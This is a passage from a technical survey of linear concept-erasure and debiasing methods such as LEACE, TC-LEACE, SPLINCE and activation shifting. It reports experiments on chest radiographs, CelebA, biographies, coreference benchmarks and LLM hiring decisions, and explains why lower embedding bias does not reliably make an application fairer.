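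If β is not zero, the overall averages still differ after TC-LEACE, by exactly as much as the association between the label and the attribute implies. An ordinary linear probe can therefore still predict gender, and an auditor who runs only that probe will wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

### Chest radiographs

The researchers tested a strong association on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was a visible chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77 and the guessing ceiling was 0.886. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs.

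| AUROC | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed both common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attack on all images together stayed below the ceiling. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. The attack on all images together would also make TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within each diagnosis.

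The linear classifier lost only about a quarter as much performance with TC-LEACE as with LEACE. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a chest tube (0.854 compared with 0.808), which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from preserving chest tubes as a shortcut, which pneumothorax classifiers are known to use.

Some of the remaining linear leakage was due to sampling error. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without pneumothorax, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they released, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. This is good evidence that the conflict in the proof occurs in real vectors, though it causes little linear leakage here.

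A third edit made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It used each image's tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube, much like the group shift described earlier as a simpler alternative to LEACE. A neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of the average difference was due to the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it created a new difference between patients with and without a tube who had the same diagnosis, as happened with the scores of nurses and surgeons.

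### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To see how the results depend on the strength of the association, the researchers used four general-purpose image models to compute vectors for CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones.

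After LEACE, a linear attacker without the task label scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new images. The strongest attacker with the label averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage in place, measured as the attacker's advantage over chance.

Most of this leakage is nonlinear information, which linear erasers leave behind whether or not the attribute is correlated with the task. The proof predicts the smaller, linear part, which grows with the association between attribute and task. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker given the label scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

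TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE also depended on the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest association (|β| above 0.11), it avoided about two thirds of LEACE's linear loss on comparisons between attribute groups. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the lowest third it did very slightly worse, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE is therefore useful when the association is strong, but it is a poor general replacement for LEACE.

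### Preserving the task with SPLINCE

Another approach guards the attribute overall and protects the task directly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE (spelled SPLICE in the 2025 version), which chooses the projection P with the smallest mean squared change that meets two conditions:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

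Here x is the vector, z is the attribute and y is the task label. LEACE uses the first condition. The second keeps the vector's covariance with the task label unchanged.

Removing an attribute that is correlated with the task can erase almost all of the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. Holstege and colleagues sampled biographies so that 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, and SAL left 0.1%. SPLINCE preserves this covariance. As the association between gender and profession grew, classifiers trained after SPLINCE outperformed those trained after LEACE or SAL by a wider margin on test data where the two were unrelated.

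But this advantage depends on how the classifier is trained. Holstege and colleagues prove that if someone retrains a linear classifier to its optimum without a penalty on large weights, all projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions. SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions, differing only in where they move the points. In the experiments, the gap between them vanished as the penalty became very small. SPLINCE is most useful when the classifier stays fixed or is trained with a substantial penalty.

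A language model's output layer is usually fixed in this way. Holstege and colleagues edited the final hidden states of three Llama models, trying to remove stereotypes about professions ("plumber") while keeping factual gender ("waitress"). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a profession's factual male score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 before the edit, 13.4 after SPLINCE and 7.7 after LEACE. Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the factual effect from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving the covariance doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same.

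SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal and guards the attribute overall, so if the two are associated, it must leave some linear leakage of the attribute within labels. On the radiographs, its results for retrained linear classifiers and attackers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

### The cost of separating shared directions

SPLINCE must delete one direction while keeping another, which is difficult when the two are nearly parallel. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate the minimum cost. Let u be the unit vector to keep and v the unit vector to delete, with a cosine of ρ. We can write

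u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s is a unit vector at right angles to v. If P keeps u and deletes v, applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. The length of Ps is therefore

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor 1/√(1 − ρ²) is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, 2.29 at ρ = 0.9, and 7.09 at ρ = 0.99. Any noise along s grows by the same factor. If u and v are parallel, no linear map can keep one and delete the other.

An orthogonal projection avoids the amplification but shrinks u to a length of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 at ρ = 0.9. The biographies are a more extreme case. The 0.1% left there by SAL, an orthogonal projection, implies a cosine of about 0.9995 between the attribute and task covariances. At that cosine, SPLINCE must amplify some direction about 32 times. It still gave better classifiers than SAL, presumably because the vectors vary little along that direction, but it would be sensible to check how much the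 edited vectors vary on new data.

Samanta and colleagues also tested the limiting case in 30 small artificial networks that represented two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Erasing information about B's presence with LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the network's squared error on A. A and B were statistically independent in these data, so the damage came entirely from the shared direction.

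A better representation can therefore reduce the loss caused by geometry, which is separate from the loss caused by correlation. Pont and Garth trained a transformation to separate the attribute from the task before applying existing erasers. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and attribute, rose by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. No such transformation can stop people from guessing gender from a correctly predicted profession.

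### Choosing between overall and within-label erasure

The choice depends mainly on whether the attribute should be allowed to influence results through the task label. A hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing pneumothorax has already accepted that the diagnosis reveals something about treatment. Within-label erasure fits this case because it targets only the information about treatment that the vectors add beyond the diagnosis. It is the linear counterpart of equalised odds, a fairness criterion that requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label.

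Overall erasure is the better choice if scores should have the same average in every group, or if the attribute should be hard to infer from the vectors, even through its correlation with the task. It also makes more sense when the labels are suspect. With the earlier résumé classifier, within-label erasure would treat the biased hiring decisions as correct and preserve their association with gender.

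On CelebA, within-label erasure had a clear benefit only when |β| was above 0.11. For weaker associations, LEACE works about as well and is simpler. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute, and the rarest combination limits how well it works on new data. Neither method is enough if the likely attacker can train a neural network. The nonlinear erasers in the previous section are designed for independence overall, not within each label, so anyone who needs within-label protection should also restrict access to the vectors.

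## Checking whether an application becomes fairer

Lower bias scores in the vectors don't reliably make an application fairer. In some experiments, projection narrowed the gap in how well a classifier recognised members of different groups, but in others it changed almost nothing or widened the gap. Much depends on how the edited vectors are used, because a classifier trained on them can use other signs of gender. Engineers therefore need to compare the application's errors before and after the edit.

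### The biographies test

Most of these experiments measure the TPR gap. The true positive rate (TPR) for nurses is the share of real nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. If it recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, the gap is 0.20. *LEACE* combines the gaps for m professions by taking their root mean square:

gap = √[ (1/m) × Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)² ], summed over the professions

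Other studies average the sizes of the gaps, which gives large gaps less weight than the root mean square does. For gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.20 and the root mean square is 0.22, so figures computed in these two ways aren't directly comparable.

The experiment used logistic regression to predict people's professions from BERT vectors of their biographies:

| Vectors and classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
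|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Edited vectors, classifier not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Edited vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper does not say clearly which classifier produced the middle row, but the contrast with refitting implies it was the one trained on the original vectors.

Erasing gender cut the gap by 58% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. It also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. But after refitting, the gap was only 20% smaller than the original.

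Linear guardedness doesn't rule this out, because the TPR gap compares women and men in the same profession, where conditional leakage can remain.

### Why refitting brings the gap back

*LEACE* reports the increase without explaining it, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men in a dataset are nurses or physicians, and that most of the nurses are women. Two coordinates of the vectors matter:

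| Group | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses and physicians | 1 | 1 |
| Women, other professions | 1 | −0.25 |
| All men | 0 | 0 |

On the second coordinate, women average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as men. LEACE therefore deletes the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

The two coordinates are interchangeable for telling nurses from physicians. A classifier with a penalty on large weights will rely on them about equally, as long as other words in the biographies already rule out the other professions. Deleting the first coordinate then halves the advantage that female nurses have over male nurses in the classifier's scores. If the engineer refits the classifier, most of the lost weight moves to the second coordinate and most of the advantage returns, because a woman in this pair of professions is still more likely to be a nurse.

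The effect of refitting a classifier after LEACE depends on its type. If it minimises squared error with no penalty on its weights, refitting it on the same data changes nothing. In whitened coordinates, the best weight for each coordinate is its covariance with the label, so deleting some coordinates doesn't affect the best weights for the others. Logistic regression learns mostly from ambiguous cases, such as biographies that could belong to a nurse or a physician. It can therefore use gender differences that are present among those cases but cancel out across the whole dataset.

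An engineer who puts an eraser in front of a trained classifier may see a large improvement that mostly disappears once someone retrains the classifier.

### An edit that widened the gap

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested hard debiasing on 397,340 biographies of people in 28 professions. For each version of the 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, they trained a new recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, and kept the vectors fixed during training. They then averaged the size of the TPR gap over professions. For four of the versions, they also trained a classifier to predict gender from the network's final representation of each biography.

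| Version | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| All words projected, pairs equalised | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| All words projected | 81.5% | 0.103 | – |
| Pairs equalised | 81.7% | 0.080 | – |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues think this happened because it removes gender from neutral words but keeps it in words such as "she". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their gender components vary widely. In the original vectors, the average component over a whole biography was −0.166 for men and −0.138 for women, and the two groups overlapped a lot. Once the neutral words' gender components are set to zero, the average depends only on the gendered words, which clearly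 separate women from men.

The slightly higher gender accuracy fits this explanation. But the network could already pick out "she" from the other words, and the paper gives no error bars, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

Projecting every word and equalising the pairs gives "he" and "she" the same vector. This worked about as well as deleting gendered words from the text, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.4 for deletion. With projection alone, the gap was larger than with the original vectors, probably because "he" and "she" still differed in other directions. For a classifier that has no legitimate use for gender, merging the pairs seems to matter more than neutralising occupations.

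### Projection that still worked after retraining

The strongest recent evidence in favour of projection comes from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. They tried to predict whether users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find an answer helpful. They took vectors from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, projected out an attribute of the answer's author, and then trained a new classifier. No author appeared in both the training and the test data.

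They compared SAL, which uses attribute labels, with a variant called H-SAL, which deletes 50 directions learned from users' descriptions of themselves. As a control, they deleted 50 random directions. The table shows some of the TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over the three models:

| Attribute and site | No edit | Random directions | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
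| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

The edits almost eliminated the reputation gap on Stack Overflow, even though the classifier was new. SAL lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and H-SAL by up to 3.9. It may have helped that the task has only two classes, because a two-class linear classifier can leak only a limited amount from guarded vectors.

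Gender was the exception. Noise is a more likely explanation for the modest results than the weak initial signal that Shao and colleagues suggest, because on Super User gender had the largest initial gap of the five attributes they tested. They inferred gender from display names, and the classifier on that site was right only 58.8% of the time. Across the study, deleting random directions moved some gaps by as much as two points, so smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect.

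### Edits before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's own weights as well as the classifier on top, which gives it more ways to undo an edit. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, edited the word embeddings in RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to predict professions from biographies without pronouns. They used SentDebias, which finds bias directions vⱼ by PCA, and added a multiplier γ:

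h′ = h − γ Σ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ

At γ = 1 this is an ordinary projection. They also tried other values between −50 and 50, which amplify or reverse the bias.

Before fine-tuning, the edit reduced the model's tendency to prefer "she" or "he" for particular occupations. After fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Across professions, these gaps between men and women at γ = 50 had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without the edit. This correlation is weak evidence about full projection, because the edit at γ = 50 is invertible and later layers can learn to reverse it. The gaps were also roughly the same at every value of γ tested, including γ = 1, which is more relevant to full projection.

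The data for the task seem to matter more than the original embeddings. Fine-tuning from random weights instead of pre-trained ones produced a similar pattern of gaps (a correlation of 0.93). In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in a profession was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's TPR to men's. Reducing the original bias by as much as the edit did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

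However, balancing the numbers of women and men in each profession didn't fix the problem. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. The share of women in a profession is probably a proxy for subtler differences in how the biographies describe women and men.

Retraining can do better than projection here. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reduced bias by fine-tuning a model on one task before adapting it to others. Steed and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that this can reduce bias in later tasks, and consider it consistent with their own results.

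A test on more recent models found small gains in fairness. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give equal probabilities to "women" and "men" in answers to questions such as who struggles to repay loans. In Llama, the difference in probability fell by 89%, from 0.560 to 0.059. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the model's embeddings to predict employment. Its equalised-odds gap, which measures differences in error rates, fell by only 4%, from 0.268 to 0.258.

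Fairness improved by a statistically significant amount on average across models and datasets. But the gap for a fine-tuned Llama classifier rose from 0.130 to 0.240 on a small credit dataset. The task data can easily reintroduce bias here, since the inputs for at least one dataset state each person's sex. Adding sex-swapped copies of the employment data reduced the gap only to 0.262 by itself, but to 0.167 when combined with the fine-tuned model.

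### Coreference with and without gendered words

Coreference resolution means working out which earlier noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test uses sentences such as "The doctor hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed". The bias score is how much better a system does when the answer fits a gender stereotype than when it contradicts one. Dawkins designed SoWinoBias to test for stereotypes in sentences without any gendered words. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the doctor, but a system that associates both beauty and nursing with women may choose the nurse.

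Dawkins trained the same coreference system with different GloVe vectors, with and without extra training sentences in which gendered words were swapped. The table shows the bias scores in points. A negative score means the system did better on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

| Vectors | WinoBias | SoWinoBias | WinoBias, swapped data | SoWinoBias, swapped data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
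| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 2.1 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | 18.3 | −7.0 | 2.4 |
| RAN-Debias | 19.6 | 10.2 | −3.7 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 7.1 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing closed about three quarters of the WinoBias gap. But it barely helped on SoWinoBias, where the stereotype connects one neutral word to another. INLP made the SoWinoBias results worse, although it had weakened the association between the test's adjectives and stereotyped occupations more than any other method. So weaker associations in the vectors didn't lead to fairer answers, even when both were measured on the same words.

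Adding swapped sentences to the training data without editing the embeddings reduced both scores more consistently than any edit did alone. Combining the swapped sentences with hard debiasing gave the best WinoBias score of any combination but the worst SoWinoBias score. Dawkins reports one result per combination, so some of these differences may be due to variation between training runs.

The results also depend on the rest of the system. RAN-Debias had a WinoBias gap of 0.4 points with an older coreference system that used only fixed word vectors, compared with 19.6 points with the newer system used here. The newer system also uses context-dependent vectors from another model, ELMo, which Dawkins did not edit.

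### Do embedding measures predict application bias?

An embedding measure that doesn't predict the effect of each edit could still be useful if it ranked systems correctly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving stereotyped pairs of words closer together or further apart. They then trained coreference and hate speech detection systems with these vectors, and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with differences in the systems' precision and recall.

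WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias for word2vec, but none for fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with recall was positive when the researchers had edited finished vectors and negative when they had rebalanced the text. For Spanish hate speech, there was no consistent relationship.

The study deliberately left out projection. Hard-debiased words keep their old neighbours, so the researchers expected projection to lower WEAT without changing how the application behaves. They did not test this prediction, and Dawkins's WinoBias results suggest that it is too pessimistic for applications that depend directly on gendered words.

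Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the embedding and application measures being compared often covered different biases. For example, one WEAT test concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. They repeated the analysis with words taken from each application's own dataset and found moderate to high correlations with some application measures, but little or none with others. Mismatched words therefore explain part of the earlier result.

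Noise can also hide a relationship. If both measures are noisy, the correlation that a study should expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't noise. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 for each measure, the study would find only 0.4.

Correlations can be very high when the measures match. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same WinoBias sentences and the same score to measure bias in language models' next-word predictions and in their answers to prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral model tested. This is strong evidence that a model keeps the same stereotypes when prompted. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias. On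 unambiguous sentences, the average bias of Llama 3 8B fell from 27.7% to 7.3% with a prompt without examples, although the occupations kept nearly the same order.

An embedding measure that correlates with application bias on one dataset may not do so on another. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset, and found almost no correlation when the embedding measure was calculated on WinoBias instead (r² = 0.025).

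The most recent comparison, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), also found a weak relationship. Eight language models guessed people's social status from Chilean surnames, then scored otherwise identical applications. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated high status 62 percentage points more probable for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. Across the models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions showed little bias to predict. The results for individual models are better evidence than the correlation, because they show that a strong association need not affect a decision when the model has relevant information about the applicant.

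Embedding measures are still not a good substitute for testing the application, although the critics are right that some of the weak correlations came from poor measurement. Choosing a well-matched measure requires the application's own data, and someone who has those data can usually test the application directly.

### What an application test must contain

1. **The real training procedure.** If the team will refit the classifier or fine-tune the model after the edit, the test should do the same. Testing the old classifier as well shows how much of the benefit retraining removes.
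2. **Fair comparisons.** Train an unedited version in the same way, and another with the same number of random directions deleted. For text, also try deleting gendered words or adding swapped examples, since either may work better than projection.
3. **New cases with known answers.** The test cases need correct labels and group labels, and nobody should have used them to fit the eraser or train the classifier. Some should contain no gendered words, so that the test can detect stereotypes like those in SoWinoBias.
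4. **Separate error rates.** Calculate them for each group within each class. A gap can shrink because the system got worse for the group it used to favour. Hard debiasing raised the WinoBias score on sentences that contradict stereotypes from 48.8 to 59.1, but it also lowered the score on the others from 77.8 to 66.5.
5. **Repeated training runs.** Differences between runs with the same settings show how large a change must be before it means anything.

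The smallest group in each class limits how small a gap the test can detect. Prost and colleagues' dataset has 136 biographies of female rappers and 1,274 of male ones (their table appears to swap the columns for women and men). Holding out 15% of the biographies for testing leaves about 20 women and 191 men. If the true TPR were 70% for both, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.09, as large as the average gap they found for the original vectors. Averaging over professions doesn't remove this error, because the calculation ignores the direction of each gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel. Repeatedly shuffling the group labels within each profession and recalculating the gap shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

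## Applying projections inside language and image-text models

A language model recalculates each token's vector at every layer, so an attribute removed at one layer can be readable again at the next. Editing every layer reduces this problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025) got the most encouraging results, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by editing every layer of four models that screened job applicants. Gaps in interview rates between groups, which had reached 12 percentage points across the study's tests, fell below 2.5 points. But nobody has shown that race or gender became unreadable in those models, and the evidence for edits in other places is weaker.

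### Where to edit a transformer

Each layer of a transformer adds two things to a token's hidden state h. Attention adds information from other tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Leaving out normalisation, which rescales the vectors, a layer computes

h′ = h + attention(h, other tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with an output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item, to score possible next tokens. Other applications pass the final vector, or an average over tokens, to a separate classifier. An engineer can edit at any of these points:

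| Place | What the edit changes | How the attribute can survive or return |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | A token's starting vector in every sentence | Later layers infer it from combinations of tokens |
| Hidden states at one layer | Every token's vector at that point | Later layers rebuild it from what is left |
| Hidden states at every layer | Every token's vector throughout the model | Other directions and nonlinear patterns still carry it |
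| One attention head | The information that this head moves between tokens | Other heads carry the same information |
| Final vector | What the output matrix or classifier receives | A nonlinear classifier recovers it |

The four-word example shows how a later layer can rebuild gender. After LEACE, the product of the first and third coordinates, rescaled to u and v as before, still separates the female words from the male ones. Many MLPs contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and four of these units can compute this product:

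uv = ½ [ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v) − ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(v − u)]

The result is −1 for both female words and 1 for both male words. If the MLP writes this number into a free coordinate, a linear probe can recover gender perfectly one step after the edit.

Attention can also restore an erased attribute. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, applied LEACE at the first of 12 layers to erase information about how widely a galaxy's light is spread. Before the edit, a linear probe on the average of the token vectors explained 90.3% of the variation in this property, and afterwards it explained none. After the next layer's attention step, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% without the edit.

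Only an attention step lay between the two measurements, so an MLP can't have rebuilt the property. It may have returned because the eraser removed it only from the plain average over tokens. Attention gives some tokens more weight than others, and a differently weighted average can still contain the property. The recovery was incomplete. At the end of the model, the share of variance explained by a probe for the galaxy's redshift (a measure of distance) fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. This result comes from one astronomy model and a physical property, so it shows that rebuilding can happen, but not how often language models rebuild gender or race.

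### SentDebias and the final vector

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted hard debiasing to whole sentences. Their method, SentDebias, has four steps:

1. Choose sets of words that differ in the attribute, such as "he" and "she", or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
2. Find natural sentences that contain these words, and swap the words to make a matching sentence for each group.
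3. Run all the sentences through the model and use PCA to find a bias subspace.
4. Subtract the component in that subspace from every new sentence vector.

This is an ordinary orthogonal projection applied to the final vector. Liang and colleagues leave out equalising because nobody can list every pair of sentences that should differ only in gender. They apply the projection to every sentence, including ones such as "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning.

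In step 3, the published SentDebias formula subtracts the average female vector from the female sentences and the average male vector from the male ones. Like the centring mistake described earlier, this cancels the difference that PCA should find. Centring each matched pair on its own midpoint avoids this.

Projection using natural sentences reduced the average size of six gender effects in BERT, measured with a version of WEAT for sentences, from 0.354 to 0.256. Using simple templates such as "This is a ..." instead reduced it only to 0.298. Debiasing BERT's individual word vectors and then averaging them gave 0.861, much worse than the unedited model, so debiasing word vectors doesn't necessarily debias sentence embeddings.

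The projection failed on some tests, which the average does not show. For gendered words with careers and family, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association in the opposite direction. In a BERT model fine-tuned on question answering, the projection moved one science-and-arts effect from −0.087 to 0.716. Scores on three language tasks fell by between 0.7 and 3.6 points. Liang and colleagues had to re-estimate the subspace each time they fine-tuned the model, since fine-tuning changes what the directions mean.

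### Erasing at every layer in order

If a separate eraser is fitted to each layer of the original model and all are switched on together, the first eraser changes the input to the second layer, so the second eraser no longer fits the vectors it receives. *LEACE* solves this with a procedure called concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser to the first layer's vectors, applies it, runs the edited vectors through that layer, and fits the next eraser to the result, repeating these steps through the last layer. Storing the hidden states took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them as needed avoids the storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

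The experiments erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several LLaMA and Pythia models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers. The erasers came immediately after normalisation, so that rescaling could not undo them. The table shows the average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
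|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| No model, token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech made Pythia 12B worse at predicting text than a table of token frequencies. Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage comes from losing part of speech. Erasing gender should do less damage because gender matters to far fewer predictions, but the experiment didn't test gender or any other social attribute. The paper calls for tests on narrower concepts.

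A related experiment erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, near the end. *LEACE* concludes that BERT uses part of speech mainly in layer 11. However, the same pattern would appear if later layers rebuilt the erased information, because an early edit leaves more layers in which to rebuild it. Probing the layers after each edit would distinguish the two explanations.

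### Shifting activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview candidates, using real IT résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps between groups small. The gaps grew when the prompts also described a real company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For example, adding details about Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

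The researchers estimated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, the edit works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states for each group over all token positions, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Divide each coordinate of r₊ − r₋ by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
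3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along u: b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Replace every hidden state v with v − (v · u − b) u.

When the edit covers both race and gender, the last step subtracts one such term for each. The model applies the edit at every token and every layer while it runs, and its weights don't change.

For one attribute, this is an orthogonal projection plus a constant. The constant doesn't change what a probe can detect, but it can strongly affect the model. Suppose the groups average 50 and 52 along u. Setting the component to 0 moves a typical hidden state by about 51, far outside the range that later layers normally receive, while setting it to 51 moves the state by about 1. In early trials, plain zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their hidden states are unusually large.

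The division in step 2, which the paper calls whitening, is simpler than the whitening in LEACE because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Because of this division, u usually doesn't point along the difference between the group averages, so the edit doesn't make them equal. Removing the LDA direction had the same drawback. If the race and gender directions aren't at right angles, subtracting both leaves a little variation along each.

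The edit nevertheless worked well on the decisions, leaving gaps that were typically under 1% and always below 2.5% across all the realistic settings. The gaps also fell when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Howard University, which is historically Black, or Georgetown University. The directions came from artificial prompts that stated race and gender explicitly, so these results are good evidence that the directions generalise. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose race subspace halved the bias but transferred poorly between prompt templates.

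The next table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

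The smallest model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The paper attributes the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise this large. If race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, the most favoured group's acceptance rate would be about 12 points above the average, so treating everyone like that group would raise the average by only about 12 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

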